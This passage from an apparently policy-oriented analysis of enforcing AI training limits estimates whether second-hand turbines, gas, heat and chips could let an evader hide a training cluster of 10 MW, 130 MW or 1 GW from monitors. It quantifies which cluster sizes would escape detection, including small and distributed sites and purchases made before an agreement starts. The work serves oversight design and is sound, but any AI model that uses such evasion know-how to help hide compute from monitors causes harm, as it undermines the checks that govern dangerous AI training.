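| 130 MW | Three of 48 MW, or nine of 14.5 MW | Five, or twelve | 240 MW, or 174 MW | 2 to 3 years |
| 1 GW | 21 of 48 MW, or 69 of 14.5 MW | 25, or 78 | 1,200 MW, or 1,131 MW | 14 to 15 years |

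Spares double the smallest purchase but add only about a fifth to the largest. A cluster powered by small machines needs less spare capacity in total, because losing one machine removes less power. If old machines were available only 90 percent of the time, the 1 GW cluster would need 28 large ones instead of 25. The other count of large machines and the count for the 10 MW cluster would stay the same.

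But a hidden cluster may not need 99 percent. It has no paying customers waiting for answers, and training software regularly saves its progress, so a power failure may erase only a few hours of work. An evader could therefore accept the counts without spares. A supplier's support also reduces the need for spare sets. Data Centre Magazine reports that a PE6000 needing maintenance can be replaced within 72 hours, though someone must have a replacement ready.

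Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that Crusoe had ordered 29 aeroderivative units, a model that GE Vernova builds new, to supply roughly 1 GW at a data center site in West Texas. Hardly anyone could buy that much from second-hand dealers without the whole trade hearing about it.

A real evader would need longer than the collection times in the table, because it would lose most sales to other buyers. The middle estimate amounts to five or six unseen machines a year at 14.5 MW each. An evader with a 5 percent chance of getting each machine would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one within a year, which would be enough for the 10 MW cluster. Its chance of getting the nine needed for 130 MW within five years would be practically zero.

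At the high estimate of 860 MW a year, unseen machines could in principle supply the 130 MW cluster within a few months and the 1 GW cluster in less than a year and a half. At the low estimate, unseen capacity would take about nine years to add up to even one small turbine. The equipment gap is therefore likely to matter at 10 MW and might matter at 130 MW, but it would be serious at 1 GW only if several of the high assumptions were right.

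### The Enverus view and the single hidden site

Noor Qureshi of Enverus told Reuters that the second-hand market is already constrained and has little excess supply, so it is unlikely to make up for much of the delay in new turbines. The middle case above is consistent with this, with about 1,075 MW a year of suitable machines worldwide still open to a new buyer before applying the unrecorded share. That would meet about 6 percent of this year's demand from American data centers alone, which Jefferies puts at nearly 17,000 MW. It is also less than 2 percent of the 60,400 MW of new gas plants that started up worldwide in 2025, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (2026).

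But 1,075 MW is more than eight times the load of the 130 MW cluster and more than a hundred times that of the 10 MW one. Qureshi's forecast that used turbines can't solve the power shortage answered a question about the industry. It is little evidence of what one determined buyer could do, so it shouldn't reassure a monitor.

The most obvious obstacle for an evader seeking second-hand turbines is competition from other buyers. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts 378,000 MW of American gas plants in development, half of them meant to power data centers directly. More than half of the data center projects have no named turbine or engine manufacturer. Martos acknowledges that many of these projects will never go ahead, but their developers are meanwhile looking at the same machines. Utilities and rural cooperatives are also buying refurbished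 turbines.

This competition raises prices and slows purchases, but a government hiding a military project could still outbid most data center developers. Competition probably helps a monitor more by creating witnesses to attempted purchases. Darayus Pardivala of Sulzer, which services turbines, told Reuters that a request for a used turbine for a data center comes in every few weeks. At that rate, one firm might get 15 or 20 such requests a year, few enough for a monitor to follow up on every one, including those that did not lead to a sale.

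The switch to piston engines is also speeding up. By Martos's count, engine capacity in development for American data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45,000 MW. Most of this is still planned new equipment, but in a few years these engines could become a large second-hand supply of small machines that suit a 10 MW site. It would help a monitor to record their serial numbers at the factory.

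ProEnergy expects its two data center customers to use their 21 turbines for five to seven years, until the grid can power the data centers. The turbines would then serve as backup, supplement grid power or go to local utilities. More than 1,000 MW could become available this way in the early 2030s, in addition to the capacity in the estimate.

### Servicing and unclear histories

Overhauled turbines can have little life left, gaps in their maintenance history and weak long-term servicing, according to Aurora Tenorio of Wood Mackenzie. There are also doubts about whether converted aircraft engines are suited to continuous use. These problems matter more for an AI cluster than for the utilities that traditionally bought used machines to cover peaks in demand. A peaking turbine might run for 500 hours a year, while one powering a cluster continuously would run for up to 8,760. A turbine with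 10,000 hours left before its next major overhaul would reach that point after 20 years of peaking use, but after about 14 months of powering a cluster.

An evader would therefore need parts and skilled mechanics within a year or two, and each order for blades under a known serial number would give the monitor another chance to find the turbine. The need for maintenance limits short projects less, because someone who needed only six months of training could run the turbine hard and never overhaul it.

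A turbine with an incomplete maintenance history is a worse purchase, because the buyer can't tell how soon it will fail. The gaps also make the turbine harder for a monitor to trace, so the least reliable turbines may be the most likely to go unseen. Buyers who need reliable power will tend to avoid these turbines, leaving them to buyers who care less about reliability.

### Gas, heat and chips

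The other limits depend heavily on cluster size. The table assumes that the turbines turn 36 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, that a cubic meter of natural gas contains 36 megajoules, and that a tanker truck of liquefied gas carries the equivalent of 27,000 cubic meters. It uses 1.3 kilowatts per H100, as before.

| What the site would need or give off | 10 MW | 130 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
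| Natural gas per day | 67,000 m³ | 870,000 m³ | 6.7 million m³ |
| Tanker trucks per day without a pipeline | 2 or 3 | About 32 | About 250 |
| Heat given off | 28 MW | 360 MW | 2,800 MW |
| H100s | 7,700 | 100,000 | 770,000 |

A 10 MW site could get its fuel by truck, and two or three deliveries a day would look normal at many factories. At 130 MW, a truck would have to arrive every 45 minutes, day and night, so the site would almost certainly need a pipeline. Somebody would have to build the connection, and the gas company's accounts would show a large new customer. A site with its own gas field would avoid the gas company, but few such sites exist, and a monitor could check them with satellite images.

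Heat is also harder to hide when a site generates its own electricity. Nearly all the energy in the fuel ends up as heat, some of it in the turbine's exhaust and the rest at the chips. A 10 MW cluster with its own turbine therefore gives off 28 MW of heat, almost three times as much as the same cluster on the grid. The exhaust is several hundred degrees hotter than the air from a cooling tower. Thermal images are therefore more useful for finding the clusters that the formula covers than those using an old grid connection.

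Cooling equipment is another sign. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. Cooling towers and a turbine beside the same small building would be a strong reason to inspect it.

Chip supply is probably the tightest limit on the largest cluster. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million AI chips to an owner and attributed 1.12 million of them to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the total. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A 1 GW cluster of H100s would need about 77 percent of those chips in one place. The 130 MW cluster would need 10 percent, and the 10 MW cluster less than 1 percent.

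As Scher and Thiergart point out, chips will also be easier to control than turbines, because so few companies are involved in making them. A second-hand turbine may pass through any of dozens of brokers, rental firms and workshops. But a few thousand chips that have already left the factory would be enough for the smallest of the three clusters.

None of these limits would reliably stop a 10 MW site, which needs only one turbine, a few trucks and less than 1 percent of the missing chips. Together, the limits would make a 1 GW site very difficult to hide, whatever the second-hand market could supply. Equipment records could make the most difference for the 130 MW cluster, since its owner would need several machines and a pipeline but could plausibly find the chips.

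### When the threshold falls

Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In July 2026, they divided the enforcement of AI agreements into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips in monitored facilities, ensuring that new chips go only to such facilities, and finding the hidden facilities that already exist. They concluded that the search for hidden facilities is the first task to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

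The other two tasks depend less on the size of a cluster. Inspectors can watch each monitored chip, so a lower threshold adds work but does not make the task impossible. New chips come from a few factories, where monitors can count them. But smaller hidden facilities are harder to recognize and more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, compared with at most about 1,300 above 10 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also use about 0.1 MW.

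The proposals they compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take the 130 MW cluster about 290 days and the 10 MW cluster more than ten years. But the 10 MW cluster could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in under six weeks. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month.

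Those 1,000 chips would draw 1.3 MW, which one ordinary piston generating set can supply. Hospitals and office buildings have similar sets for backup, and rental firms move them around constantly. Even complete records of turbine sales would not help. Satellite search also becomes less effective at these sizes, for the same reason, so a monitor can't count on power-equipment records to make up for what the images miss.

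Koopmanschap and Barten expect the threshold to fall over time, because better training methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous system. Training across separate sites would also make each site smaller, but an evader relying on second-hand turbines would have to buy more of them. Twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s would need at least 20 machines, one per site, while the same chips at a single site would need nine small turbines. Even if each purchase had a 90 percent chance of going unseen, all nine would escape notice 39 percent of the time and all 20 only 12 percent. Finding one machine would not reveal the other 19 sites, but it would start an investigation.

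Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if monitors fully controlled new chips, they would need to search for hidden facilities only when the agreement began. That makes the years before an agreement especially important for power equipment. At the middle estimate of 80 MW a year, about 400 MW of second-hand machines would have gone unseen in the five years before the agreement took effect. Dealers take down listings and workshops discard old job files, so many of those machines would be much harder to trace if monitors waited until the agreement began.
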